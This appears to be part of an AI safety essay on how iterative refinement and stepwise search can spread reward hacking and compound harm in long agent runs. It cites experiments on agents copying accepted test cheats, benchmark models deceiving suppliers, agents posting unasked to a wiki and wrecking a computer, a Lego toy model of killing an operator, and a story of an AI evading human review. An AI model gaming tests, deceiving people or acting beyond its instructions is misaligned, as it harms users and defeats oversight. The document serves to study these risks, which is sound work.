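*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how one cheat affects later attempts. Each agent got a programming problem with one wrong visible test, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

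Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The table shows results for the same model under other conditions.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
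|---|---|
| An empty record | 4 of 68 |
| An empty record and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 |
| An accepted cheat, shown as the agent's own earlier attempt | 72 of 84 |
| The same cheat, shown as a teammate's work | 84 of 84 |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 59 of 172 |

The third row is closest to iterative refinement. The agents copied a cheat slightly less often when it appeared to be their own, but 86% still did so.

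The last row shows a weakness of refinement that best-of-n doesn't have. The reviewer approved only one of the 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A rejected candidate has no further influence in best-of-n, but in refinement it can stay in the prompt and show the model a way to pass the test. Vaid suggests that a cheat in the record provides a method, and that the "accepted" label also works as permission.

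Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem were also more likely to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation. Although the second problem's record started empty, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen an accepted cheat. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over in a new conversation with only the first agent's notes, where the figures were 39% and 32%.

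On one of the two problems, cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The effect of accepted cheats also depended on the model. It was strong for every OpenAI model in the study, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Putting earlier attempts into the prompt therefore does not always lead to in-context reward hacking.

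### Does refinement game evaluators more than best-of-n?

Copying earlier cheats doesn't by itself make the final result of refinement worse than that of best-of-n. Suppose a model cheats on 7% of its attempts, and only cheats get the top score. Ten independent attempts have a 52% chance of including at least one cheat, and best-of-10 then returns a cheat. A chain of ten refinements has the same chance if honest failures in the prompt don't affect the rate of cheating. Most attempts after the first cheat may copy it, but one cheat is already enough for best-of-10 to return a cheat too.

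Refinement is riskier if the feedback makes the first cheat more likely. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. Refinement is also riskier if an exploit takes several steps that each raise the score, because the search can find them one at a time.

A fair test would give both methods the same flawed evaluator, the same amount of computation, and a task where honest work can also score well. None of the experiments described here meets all three conditions, though the one by McKee-Reid and colleagues comes closest. In its main task, a model could earn a high reward only by making an unfinished checklist look complete, which OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini never did in 10,000 independent attempts.

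They then showed the model its low reward after each failure and asked it to reflect before trying again. The model eventually falsified the checklist in about ten of 512 such runs (2%). Even if every run had used ten attempts, that would be about one success per 500 attempts. At that rate, the 10,000 independent attempts should have produced about 20 successes, so chance is unlikely to explain why they produced none. With reflection, the rate for more capable models rose from just above zero to as much as 97% of runs.

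This comparison counts attempts rather than computation, and reflections and longer prompts make each attempt use more computation. Honest work couldn't earn a high reward, so the result doesn't show how often refinement leads to cheating when better work can also raise the score.

In a separate experiment, McKee-Reid and colleagues gave independent attempts and refinement the same budget of output tokens to collect examples of successful gaming as training data. On the first task, gaming meant agreeing with a user's views on a philosophical question. Independent attempts produced 928 examples over three runs, compared with 243 for refinement. Agreeing with the user is an easy strategy to find, so new attempts were a better use of tokens than reflection.

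On the second task, where gaming meant overpraising a user's weak poems, refinement produced 161 examples and independent attempts produced 89. This result is harder to interpret because each method was by then using a model trained on that method's earlier examples. Together with the checklist results, it suggests that refinement has an advantage mainly when an exploit is rare. If a model often finds the exploit without refinement, best-of-n may produce just as much gaming with the same compute.

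## How do ordinary actions lead an agent into unfamiliar situations?

An agent usually takes its first action in a situation its developers anticipated, such as a tidy folder of code and a clear request. It takes its hundredth action in whatever situation the first 99 have produced. A series of familiar actions can therefore bring the agent to a state it never encountered in training, even without an evaluator steering it there.

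### Chance, selection and lasting changes

An agent can sometimes reach an unfamiliar situation just by chance. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to one, an agent that takes 2,000 actions has an 86% chance of getting there at least once.

Random actions tend to move an agent slowly, though, because changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Suppose an agent keeps a large folder of notes, and each action adds or deletes one note with equal probability. After 10,000 actions, the number of notes has typically changed by about 100. Now suppose the agent proposes two actions each time, and an evaluator picks an addition whenever one is proposed. As in the coin-flip example, three quarters of the actions then add a note, and the folder grows by about 5,000 notes over the same number of actions. Each action is still one the agent would propose half the time.

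Agents also make changes that remain after a run ends, such as a new file, an open account or a sent message. The next agent may have an empty prompt and still start work in an environment that earlier runs have changed. Many short runs can therefore add up to a long chain of actions, as when cheating spread between Vaid's agents through a shared record.

Restarting a task will usually avoid a chance accident, and removing the evaluator will stop the selection, but neither will undo a change to the environment.

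### How a small error rate becomes a large cost

The classic analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the program's mistakes can compound because its own actions determine which situations it faces next. In the worst case, its total error grows with the square of the task's length.

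Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Let ε be the probability that the imitator would choose a different action, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters. The bound follows in three steps:

1. Over one of the expert's runs, the chance that the imitator would disagree at least once is at most the sum of its chances of disagreeing at each step, T × ε.
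2. Until the first disagreement, the imitator is in the same situations as the expert and pays the same costs.
3. After it, the imitator may be somewhere the expert never went, so the recordings offer no guidance. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which is at most T in total.

Multiplying the chance of a disagreement by the largest possible damage gives

extra cost ≤ (T × ε) × T = εT².

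With one disagreement per 10,000 steps, the bound is 1 for a task of 100 steps and 100 for a task of 1,000 steps, so making a task ten times as long makes the bound a hundred times as large.

Some tasks do behave this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It is like keeping track of whether a switch is on or off. One slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip cancels it. With one slip per 1,000 steps, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong answers over 100 steps and 284 over 1,000. If each slip affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

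### What can stop the growth

The bound assumes that everything goes wrong after the first mistake. Someone who loses track of a switch can usually just look at it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell prove that if the expert could recover from any single wrong action at an extra cost of at most u, then

extra cost ≤ u × T × ε.

The proof compares policies that let the imitator act for the first few steps and then hand over to the expert. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss when the expert acts from then on, delaying the handover by one step adds at most u times the chance that the imitator gets that step wrong. After T such delays, the imitator performs the whole T-step task. If u stays the same as tasks get longer, the added loss grows only in proportion to their length.

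In this version, ε has to be the imitator's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. The imitator, as well as the expert, has to know how to recover from a mistake, but an expert who never makes the mistake never demonstrates the recovery. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, addresses this by running the current policy, asking the expert what to do in each situation that comes up, adding the answers to the training data and training again. It did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

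DAgger needs an expert who can keep answering questions. According to *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014), most methods of this kind also learn only which action was correct, not how much worse the others would have been. They therefore treat a harmless mistake the same as a disastrous one.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain copying can avoid much of the growth in errors without asking the expert any questions. Their learner trains with the same logarithmic loss as a language model. They measure how often the imitator would depart from the expert anywhere in a complete run, rather than counting errors step by step.

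This is easiest to see when every candidate policy is deterministic. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in 1% of runs has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of matching all of 1,000 demonstrations, whether each run has ten steps or 10,000. Longer demonstrations have more steps where a bad candidate can differ from the expert, so if errors are spread out, the error rate per step has to be lower on longer tasks with the same number of demonstrations. The εT² bound is still correct, but ε doesn't stay fixed as T grows.

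With N candidate policies, n demonstrations and a total reward between 0 and R, their guarantee is

shortfall in reward ≤ 8 × R × log(2N/δ) / n,

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, the shortfall is at most 1.5% of R. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula. If only the final result earns a reward, length makes no difference. If every step can earn up to one point, R equals the number of steps, and the shortfall grows in proportion to length instead of its square.

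Three conditions limit how far this applies to language models:

- The number of candidates must not grow with the length of the task. This is reasonable when the same network chooses every action, as a transformer does.
- One of the candidates has to be the expert's exact policy. If even the best candidate makes some errors at each step, the extra factor of length can come back.
- The expert has to be deterministic for the strongest result. With a variable expert and rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, even if the learner may ask questions. People who write text or use computers are certainly variable.

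Longer tasks did not noticeably increase the shortfall in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, but they did in a task where a model had to close brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to the expert's policy, which takes a more complex network to represent as the sequences get longer.

All of these results concern an imitator that tries to match an expert and sometimes fails. They don't cover an agent whose actions are selected for a high score. Such an agent's departures from the expert may all be in the same direction.

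### Errors that breed errors

A language model's earlier answers stay in the prompt, so its own output becomes part of its situation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this matters with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total.

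If a model gets each step right with the same probability p, and one error spoils the task, it has an even chance of completing

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of being free of errors within 15 turns.

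Accuracy at each turn also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not by itself make later turns count as wrong. They considered whether models do worse with long prompts in general or because the prompt contains their own mistakes.

To separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so prompt length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy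 to length over 100 turns, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

This fits the picture of a model as a mixture of writers, in which a history full of mistakes looks like a careless writer's work. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of errors.

For Qwen3 models that reason before answering, the effect disappeared. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had made these models aim for success rather than for a likely continuation. The models' written reasoning also didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing the history helped models that don't reason, whereas telling them to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem. (The million-move Towers of Hanoi run combined a short prompt with voting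 on every move, which stopped errors from building up.)

The arithmetic task is unusually easy to restart because a model needs only the latest total, whereas an agent repairing a large program must account for what it has already changed. In an appendix, Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including web shopping and household tasks in a text-based simulation. A model that isn't affected by wrong sums may still follow other kinds of bad examples, as the agents that copied accepted cheats did.

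### A year with a vending machine

Running a small business takes thousands of simple actions with lasting effects. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine and found that their performance often deteriorated over long runs, even though each part of the job was simple.

More recent models do much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money from a vending machine. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, restocks the machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. Suppliers may go out of business or try to cheat it, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

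OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average. Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. If one message in 1,000 caused an error that ruined the business, only about 5% of runs would survive 3,000 messages. The successful models must therefore make potentially fatal mistakes much less often, or recover from most of them.

An agent can make a steady profit through improper actions. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments as a written policy. Keeping unpaid goods is clearly wrong without any theory of long chains, but Grok's policy also shows how one decision can last, because a rule in an agent's notes can shape many later actions without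 the agent reconsidering it.

A simulation can also be an unfamiliar situation itself. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on the benchmark in November 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model suspected all year that it was being tested, and it recalled details of a paper about the benchmark. When a supplier failed or a customer complained, it suspected a trick. It also placed small orders and so missed out on wholesale discounts. Its result may therefore reflect how a model acts when it thinks it is being tested more than its ability to run a business.

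Real businesses run by AI agents have gone worse. IntuitionLabs recounts that in mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs launched Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small office shop in San Francisco. Later, two agents ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, one as shopkeeper and the other as chief executive. They started with $1,000, and Futurism reports that purchases including a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish ruined the business financially.

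Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that reporters had systematically manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock. This is selection in one direction, but done by the reporters, who could try many requests and build on whichever ones worked. A simulated customer who wants a refund puts much less pressure on an agent than a group of reporters does.

The latest trials with real money have produced small losses. On Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AI agents think up and run their own businesses, a service called Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs had made two and lost $503. But a business can fail because nobody wants its product, even if its agent does nothing strange. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, points out that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.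 We need the sequence of actions to learn whether ordinary ones led to something unusual.

### Seventeen thousand posts on a quiet wiki

OpenAI disclosed many incidents in 2026, but the sequence of actions is public for only a few. Outside researchers revealed the best-documented incident. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a group led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it hadn't publicly disclosed this.

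People had made only about 20 edits to the wiki in the previous decade. At that rate, 17,000 would have taken 8,500 years. The researchers could reconstruct deleted pages because the wiki kept its edit history, so the order of events is at least partly public:

1. The wiki sits almost unused for years.
2. An agent adds a post. Taken alone, this is one of the most ordinary things anyone can do on a wiki.
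3. More posts follow, and each one stays on the site.
4. The agents' posts far outnumber the edits people had made in a decade, and any agent that visits now finds a very different site from the one that existed before.

The last state clearly shows a lasting change that no single edit could have made, but the first post may already have been improper. Editing a wiki is normal for a contributor, but an agent that wasn't told to publish anything shouldn't write on a stranger's website. If these agents had no such instruction, the incident began with one bad decision and grew through repetition. An edit history can't show whether that happened, because it records what the agents wrote but not their instructions or what they had read beforehand.

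OpenAI then began publishing its own reports. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", an action that looks improper no matter how ordinary the earlier actions were. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

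*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, October 2026) reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new incidents as critical, yet months passed before it found or disclosed them. By then the company had published 19 cases, most from May or June. The delay is weak evidence for composition, because we would expect it if each action looked harmless to whoever was monitoring the agents, but also if nobody was looking closely.

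### A computer that would not start

In a smaller case, an agent made a desktop computer unusable. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, described the incident publicly in 2024, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites it as an example of how tools contribute to incidents.

| What the agent did | Was it ordinary? |
|---|---|
| Found the desktop on the local network and connected to it | Yes, this was the whole request |
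| Looked at information about the system | Yes, and harmless |
| Began upgrading the software, including the core of the operating system | Routine maintenance, but nobody had asked for it |
| Edited the settings that control how the computer starts | A common follow-up to such an upgrade, but risky |

Afterwards the computer would no longer start. Administrators do all of these things regularly, and a reviewer who saw only the command to upgrade the software would probably have approved it, while one who also knew the request would have asked why the agent was still working. Carrying on after finishing the task was mildly improper. The damage also required a combination of routine actions on a machine where the changes were permanent.

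So neither case is a pure example of composition. Both include a step that went, or probably went, beyond what someone had asked for, and that step mattered because of the ordinary actions that followed it.

### Telling composition from a single bad decision

Most public accounts give too little detail for even this much analysis. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that draws mainly on system cards (the safety documents that companies publish with new models), notes that incidents are hard to interpret because the available material is often very limited. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that companies keep the information investigators would need and provide it on request. For agents, it highlights the tools they used and their written reasoning.

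With complete logs, investigators could recreate the environment as it was before each step and let the same agent choose again many times. If 19 of 20 steps are common choices but the agent makes the other only once in 10,000 tries, that suggests a single rare decision led to the result. If the agent often makes all 20 choices, the result probably came from their combination. Investigators should compare kinds of action, such as "deletes the folder", because the exact wording of a long command is nearly always improbable.

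A common choice can still be a bad one, so reviewers would also have to judge each step. They would need to know the request and the situation at that point but not how the run ended, because hindsight makes almost any step before an accident look suspicious.

Changing one step and checking whether the harm disappears is not enough to explain the harm. In the earlier example of a crash that takes ten days of selling in a row, changing any one of those days prevents that crash, even though no single sale was a mistake. It helps more to let the agent continue after the change. If the ten days of selling came about by chance, another such run is very unlikely to follow. But if a selection rule favours selling, the agent goes back to selling the next day and causes a crash ten days later.

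Investigators can find lasting causes by resetting one part of the situation at a time. If a fresh agent with an empty prompt repeats the behaviour in the altered environment, the files, accounts or messages there are probably the cause. If the behaviour continues only when the old conversation is present, the history in the prompt is the more likely cause. These tests have to run in a copy of the environment, because investigators can restore a folder from a backup but can't undo the effects of an email that people have already read.

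## Are results outside the base distribution more dangerous?

Rarity under the base policy doesn't make a result dangerous, but it does weaken a guarantee. For any kind of harm,

P(harm | success) ≤ P(harm) / P(success),

because runs that are both harmful and successful can't be more common than harmful runs. If the base policy succeeds on 1% of attempts and does harm on one in a million, at most one success in 10,000 involves harm. (A quantilizer with q = 1% has the same bound.) If it succeeds only once in a trillion attempts, the right-hand side is a million, which rules nothing out. Every success might involve harm, or none might.

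### Ordinary steps that people can inspect

The optimistic argument starts from the fact that search is only useful when good results are rare. If one attempt in three produced a cure for a disease, nobody would need to search for it. So most results worth searching for are improbable under the base policy. The error-free Towers of Hanoi run was one such result, and it put nobody at risk.

Optimists can add that people or software can check the steps of a long search. Two commenters debated this under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), an essay by AI safety researcher Alex Turner. One proposed training a copy of the model to flag egregiously bad actions. The copy would get the same information as the agent, which would about double the computation, and the agent would pause whenever the copy flagged an action. In a tree search, the copy would check every branch. The commenter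 expected this to catch cases where an AI takes a few disastrous actions that a careful human reviewer would have recognised, but didn't claim that it would make the whole system safe.

The other commenter replied that many innocuous actions can add up to a scheme. An agent only has to take the next step, while the supervisor may need to understand the whole plan to see anything wrong. A search can also select for harmful steps that the supervisor misses. If a supervisor catches 99% of the harmful versions of a step, a search that tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

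Moderate choices can also preserve the base policy's good habits when those habits concern single steps. For example, if no step deletes a file, the whole run deletes none. But moderate choices don't reliably preserve properties that depend on how steps combine, as in the earlier example where ten days of selling crashed the stock.

Turner's essay criticises a counting argument about training, so it doesn't directly support the optimistic reading. The argument is that among the models that would score well, schemers outnumber honest ones, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalise. Nearly all the functions that fit a set of four-digit addition problems fail on new ones, yet networks trained on such problems do get new ones right.

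This reply is about what training produces and covers little of what a search does with the trained model. Turner also excludes systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously, and says the essay is not a positive argument that alignment is easy. Turner's first listed worry is people using extra software to turn models into agents and giving them large projects, so long agent runs are one of the cases Turner considers dangerous.

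### Why a hard goal might favour harm

Pessimists can first argue that testing the base model limits the risk of one-round selection but not of a long stepwise search. After a million test runs without harm, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about three in a million. Best-of-100 could raise that rate at most 100-fold, to about three in 10,000. In stepwise selection, the factors from each step multiply, so after a few steps the same tests no longer give a useful limit.

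MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) offers an argument that harm becomes more common among the rare successes. Rob Bensinger imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans anyone could write, weighted by length. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing a way to run fast copies of human brains on computers. Bensinger argues that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Such a plan usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. It is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats, and people are both a resource and a possible threat.

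A search that builds on a language model's proposals doesn't draw plans at random, so Bensinger's argument also needs the premise that current methods are on track to produce systems whose plans are more like randomly drawn ones than like those of brilliant humans. Bensinger thinks this would be true even of systems trained to imitate people, if they became capable enough, but is unsure whether GPT-like systems could become that capable. The mathematical proofs that AI models found in 2026 are a weak test of the argument, because a model can write a proof without acquiring resources or overcoming opposition.

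### A tower of Lego bricks

A toy model from online discussions of AI safety shows how conditioning on success can favour harm. An agent has to build a Lego tower while a human operator stands nearby. At each of N steps it must add a brick, or it fails. It chooses independently each time from four actions:

- place a normal brick, with probability 1/4,
- place a wobbly brick, with probability 1/4,
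- press a button that kills the operator, and also place a normal brick, with probability p = 10⁻²⁰, or
- do nothing, with the remaining probability of almost 1/2.

The tiny p represents very thorough safety training. In the model, further training then makes the agent always succeed by keeping only the successful runs, in their original proportions.

In the lenient version of the game, both kinds of brick are acceptable, so killing the operator is only one possible way to place a brick. The chance that a successful run includes it is about 2p × N, which stays negligible until N approaches 10²⁰.

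In the strict version, the operator is clumsy and knocks over any tower with a wobbly brick in it. A run that spares the operator has to place a normal brick every time, which has probability (1/4)ᴺ. Once the operator is dead, wobbly bricks are fine too, and each remaining step succeeds with probability of about 1/2. Adding up all the points at which the agent might first press the button gives about 4p × (1/2)ᴺ. Among successful runs, the odds of killing to sparing are therefore about

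4p × 2ᴺ to 1.

They double with every extra brick.

| Bricks | Chance that an ordinary run succeeds (strict) | Killing, given success (strict) | Killing, given success (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 50 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 1 in 22,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 65 | 2 × 10⁻³⁹ | 60% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 75 | 10⁻⁴² | 99.9% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

To keep the operator reasonably safe while the agent builds a 1,000-brick tower, safety training would have to reduce p to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰¹. Similar results hold if the agent can press the button only on its first turn, or if the task is a maze with a shortcut that halves the route but kills someone.

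The lenient version shows that improbability alone isn't the cause. A lenient tower of 140 bricks is about as improbable as a strict tower of 75, at roughly one in 10⁴² runs. Yet only about three in 10¹⁸ successful lenient runs include the killing. The difference is that in the strict version, one harmful action makes every later step more likely to succeed.

### Could any search get there?

Even with a billion complete runs, best-of-n has only about a 10⁻³³ chance of building the strict 75-brick tower. The chance that the agent presses the button in any of those runs is less than one in a billion, so almost certainly the tower would fail and the operator would survive. A billion samples are enough for towers of about 15 bricks, but at that height only about one success in 760 trillion involves killing the operator.

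This protection depends on how small p is. If safety training had only reduced the chance of pressing the button to one in 1,000 per step, killing would be about as common as sparing among runs that successfully built an eight-brick tower. An ordinary run would succeed about once in 32,000 attempts, so repeated sampling could easily produce a success.

Suppose a stepwise search for the 75-brick tower draws 50 actions at each step, and an evaluator picks a normal brick whenever there is one. The search finishes the tower more than 99.99% of the time, after 3,750 draws. The chance that any of those draws is the button is below one in 10¹⁶. So a search can make a result with a base probability of 10⁻⁴² almost certain, with very little risk to the operator. This is possible because the search doesn't keep successful runs in their original proportions.

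An evaluator behaves differently if it gives each unfinished tower its ideal score, which is the base policy's chance of completing that tower. After the first step, the ideal score is about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times as high for a run in which the operator is dead as for a run with one normal brick. A search that chose each action in proportion to its base probability times this score would press the button on the first step half the time.

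A search that only considers actions it has drawn would need about 10²⁰ draws to find the button, while one that reads the probability of every action directly would find it at once. Software can read the probability of every possible next token in a language model, but not of every long command an agent might issue.

With less thorough safety training, a stepwise search doesn't need such a list. Suppose the base policy presses the button once in 10,000 steps. An ordinary 75-step run then includes the killing 0.75% of the time. With 50 draws per step and an evaluator that only checks for normal bricks, and so can't distinguish the button from one, the figure is about 3%. With an evaluator that picks the highest ideal score, it is about 31%, because the search selects the button almost every time it is drawn. The evaluator that better predicts success is more dangerous here because its score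 doesn't account for the operator's life.

### Skill, refusal and the choice of plans

The exponential growth also depends on the agent's actions being independent, but a real model's choices within a run tend to be related. Suppose one run in 1,000 comes from a careful builder who always places normal bricks, except for the same 10⁻²⁰ chance of pressing the button. Then about one run in 1,000 succeeds at 75 bricks. By the inequality at the start of this section, at most about 10⁻¹⁵ of the successes involve a killing, so success comes from careful work far more often than from killing.

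Guaranteed success also matters, because it rules out an agent that would rather fail than do harm. A developer could discard every run in which the agent pressed the button. Success would then be about 1,500 times rarer at 75 bricks, so the developer would need to sample more runs, but none of the remaining successes would harm the operator.

Turner makes a general version of this point in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as gaining power. Turner distinguishes this from Bensinger's claim that most plans that achieve one hard goal are dangerous. Calling most plans dangerous requires a distribution over plans, and that distribution is an assumption about how an AI chooses. The world determines how much success an agent gives up by acting safely, which Turner calls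 the alignment tax, but whether the agent accepts that loss depends on the agent.

In the Lego game, a skilled base policy gains less from a harmful shortcut. If the policy places a normal brick 99% of the time and a wobbly one 0.5% of the time, killing the operator hardly improves its chances of success. Killing the operator then overtakes sparing them only at around 8,100 bricks, compared with 65 before.

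One commenter objected that counting can still be informative. If you close a sliding door between two containers of gas, you won't trap nearly all the gas on one side, because very few arrangements of the molecules look like that. This explanation holds even though someone could in principle sort the molecules by opening and shutting the door fast enough. The commenter left open whether AI plans resemble the gas. Turner replied that it would still be wrong to blame the space of programs rather than the way people generate programs from it. Counting works for the gas because moving molecules spread out over nearly all their possible arrangements. A language model's proposals are much more selective, so the number of possible plans is a poor guide to a search that has moved only a little way from those proposals.

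Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also questions whether an agent would do something just because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad argues that the case for an AI catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many AI agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, and that leading arguments don't establish this claim.

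Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave moral reasons. The refusal is evidence about the base policy, but an agent that pressed the Lego button once in 10²⁰ steps would also pass every test anyone could run, and conditioning on success would still make it kill. Long searches could also do far smaller kinds of damage, so they are worth worrying about even for someone who rejects forecasts of human disempowerment.

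### Deception without a deceptive step

The Lego game has one obviously terrible action, so a supervisor who checked every step could stop it. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares describes a case in which no single step would look wrong.

In the story, an AI sends experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception so thoroughly that it shuts down any thought about getting around human review. Long lists of instructions lead to delays because people check them. The AI notices the delays but wrongly infers that a very long list might lock up the laboratory for 200 years. It tries to work out which instructions cause delays, but it keeps cutting off this reasoning because it comes too close to thinking about the reviewers.

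A part of the AI that monitors stalled work then tries a method that has helped with other problems. It translates the problem into an abstract network of points and weighted links, like those it uses for strategy games. Some points represent the human operators, and some weights represent how carefully each operator checks. A routine search through the network finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long list after about a dozen much shorter ones. The block on deceptive thoughts doesn't trigger because it has never had to work on abstract networks. The AI has found a way around human review using methods that are all useful and harmless in other settings.

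Soares calls the story fanciful and unlikely, but uses it to illustrate the general claim that if deceiving the operators would help an AI do its task, a system that is good at finding useful facts may discover this in a way nobody has blocked. Developers can train it to avoid obvious deception without making it much less useful, but training it not to combine useful methods in new ways would cripple it. Soares sees two solutions, which are to build the AI so that deception wouldn't help it, or to understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless methods start to combine into deception.

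Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, asked why the nearest way around the block would be a translation into an abstract network rather than something much more mundane. Xu also thought that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly plan to train it to report its reasoning faithfully, rather than just penalising deception. Soares replied that some researchers at large companies seem to think penalties might be enough. Soares added that honest reporting may also fail to carry over as an AI becomes more capable.

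The story shows that harmless steps can combine to cause harm, but not how often a search would find such a combination. The combination also doesn't have to be rare. If an AI often met the same obstacle, it might find the same way round every time. Rarity matters because developers can only train and test against behaviour they have seen or imagined, and they are less likely to have seen a rare combination.

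### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides can accept all of the arithmetic and still disagree, partly about how often harmful actions make the rest of a task easier. If they seldom do, most searches are like the lenient Lego game, where greater length adds little risk. More searches are like the strict version if many ambitious goals reward an agent for gaining access, money or freedom from oversight. A coding task with exact tests for each function offers little reward for harm, whereas a year of running a business offers a lot.

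Optimists and pessimists also differ on what the base policy and the evaluator contribute. Optimists expect the model to propose enough good steps for a search to succeed using only those, and the evaluator to give bad steps low scores. Pessimists expect the good steps to run out on the hardest tasks, so that a search that continues until it succeeds will use bad ones. On this view, search becomes more dangerous as the goal moves further beyond what the policy can do by ordinary means. A more capable policy could then make the same goal safer to pursue, but only until developers use it for harder goals.

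The last disagreement is about whether reviewers could see the harm in time. A reviewer who examines the Lego agent's actions one by one will notice the button, but one who examines the laboratory AI's messages will see only a dozen short requests and a long one. Reviewers need to know what the agent is trying to do and which human checks its actions bypass.

Researchers could measure some of this directly by giving agents two versions of a task that differ only in whether a forbidden action makes later steps easier, then varying the task's length and the amount of search. If agents used the forbidden action more on longer tasks, but only in the version where it helps, the Lego game would describe real agents well. If their use of it stayed flat in both versions, that would suggest they had enough acceptable ways to succeed, or would rather fail than use it.

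## Can a many-step search be kept close to the base policy?

Each step of a stepwise search can make a harmful output more likely, up to some limit. These limits multiply across steps, so after enough steps the combined limit rules nothing out. The most direct fix is to set one limit for the whole run and divide it among the steps.

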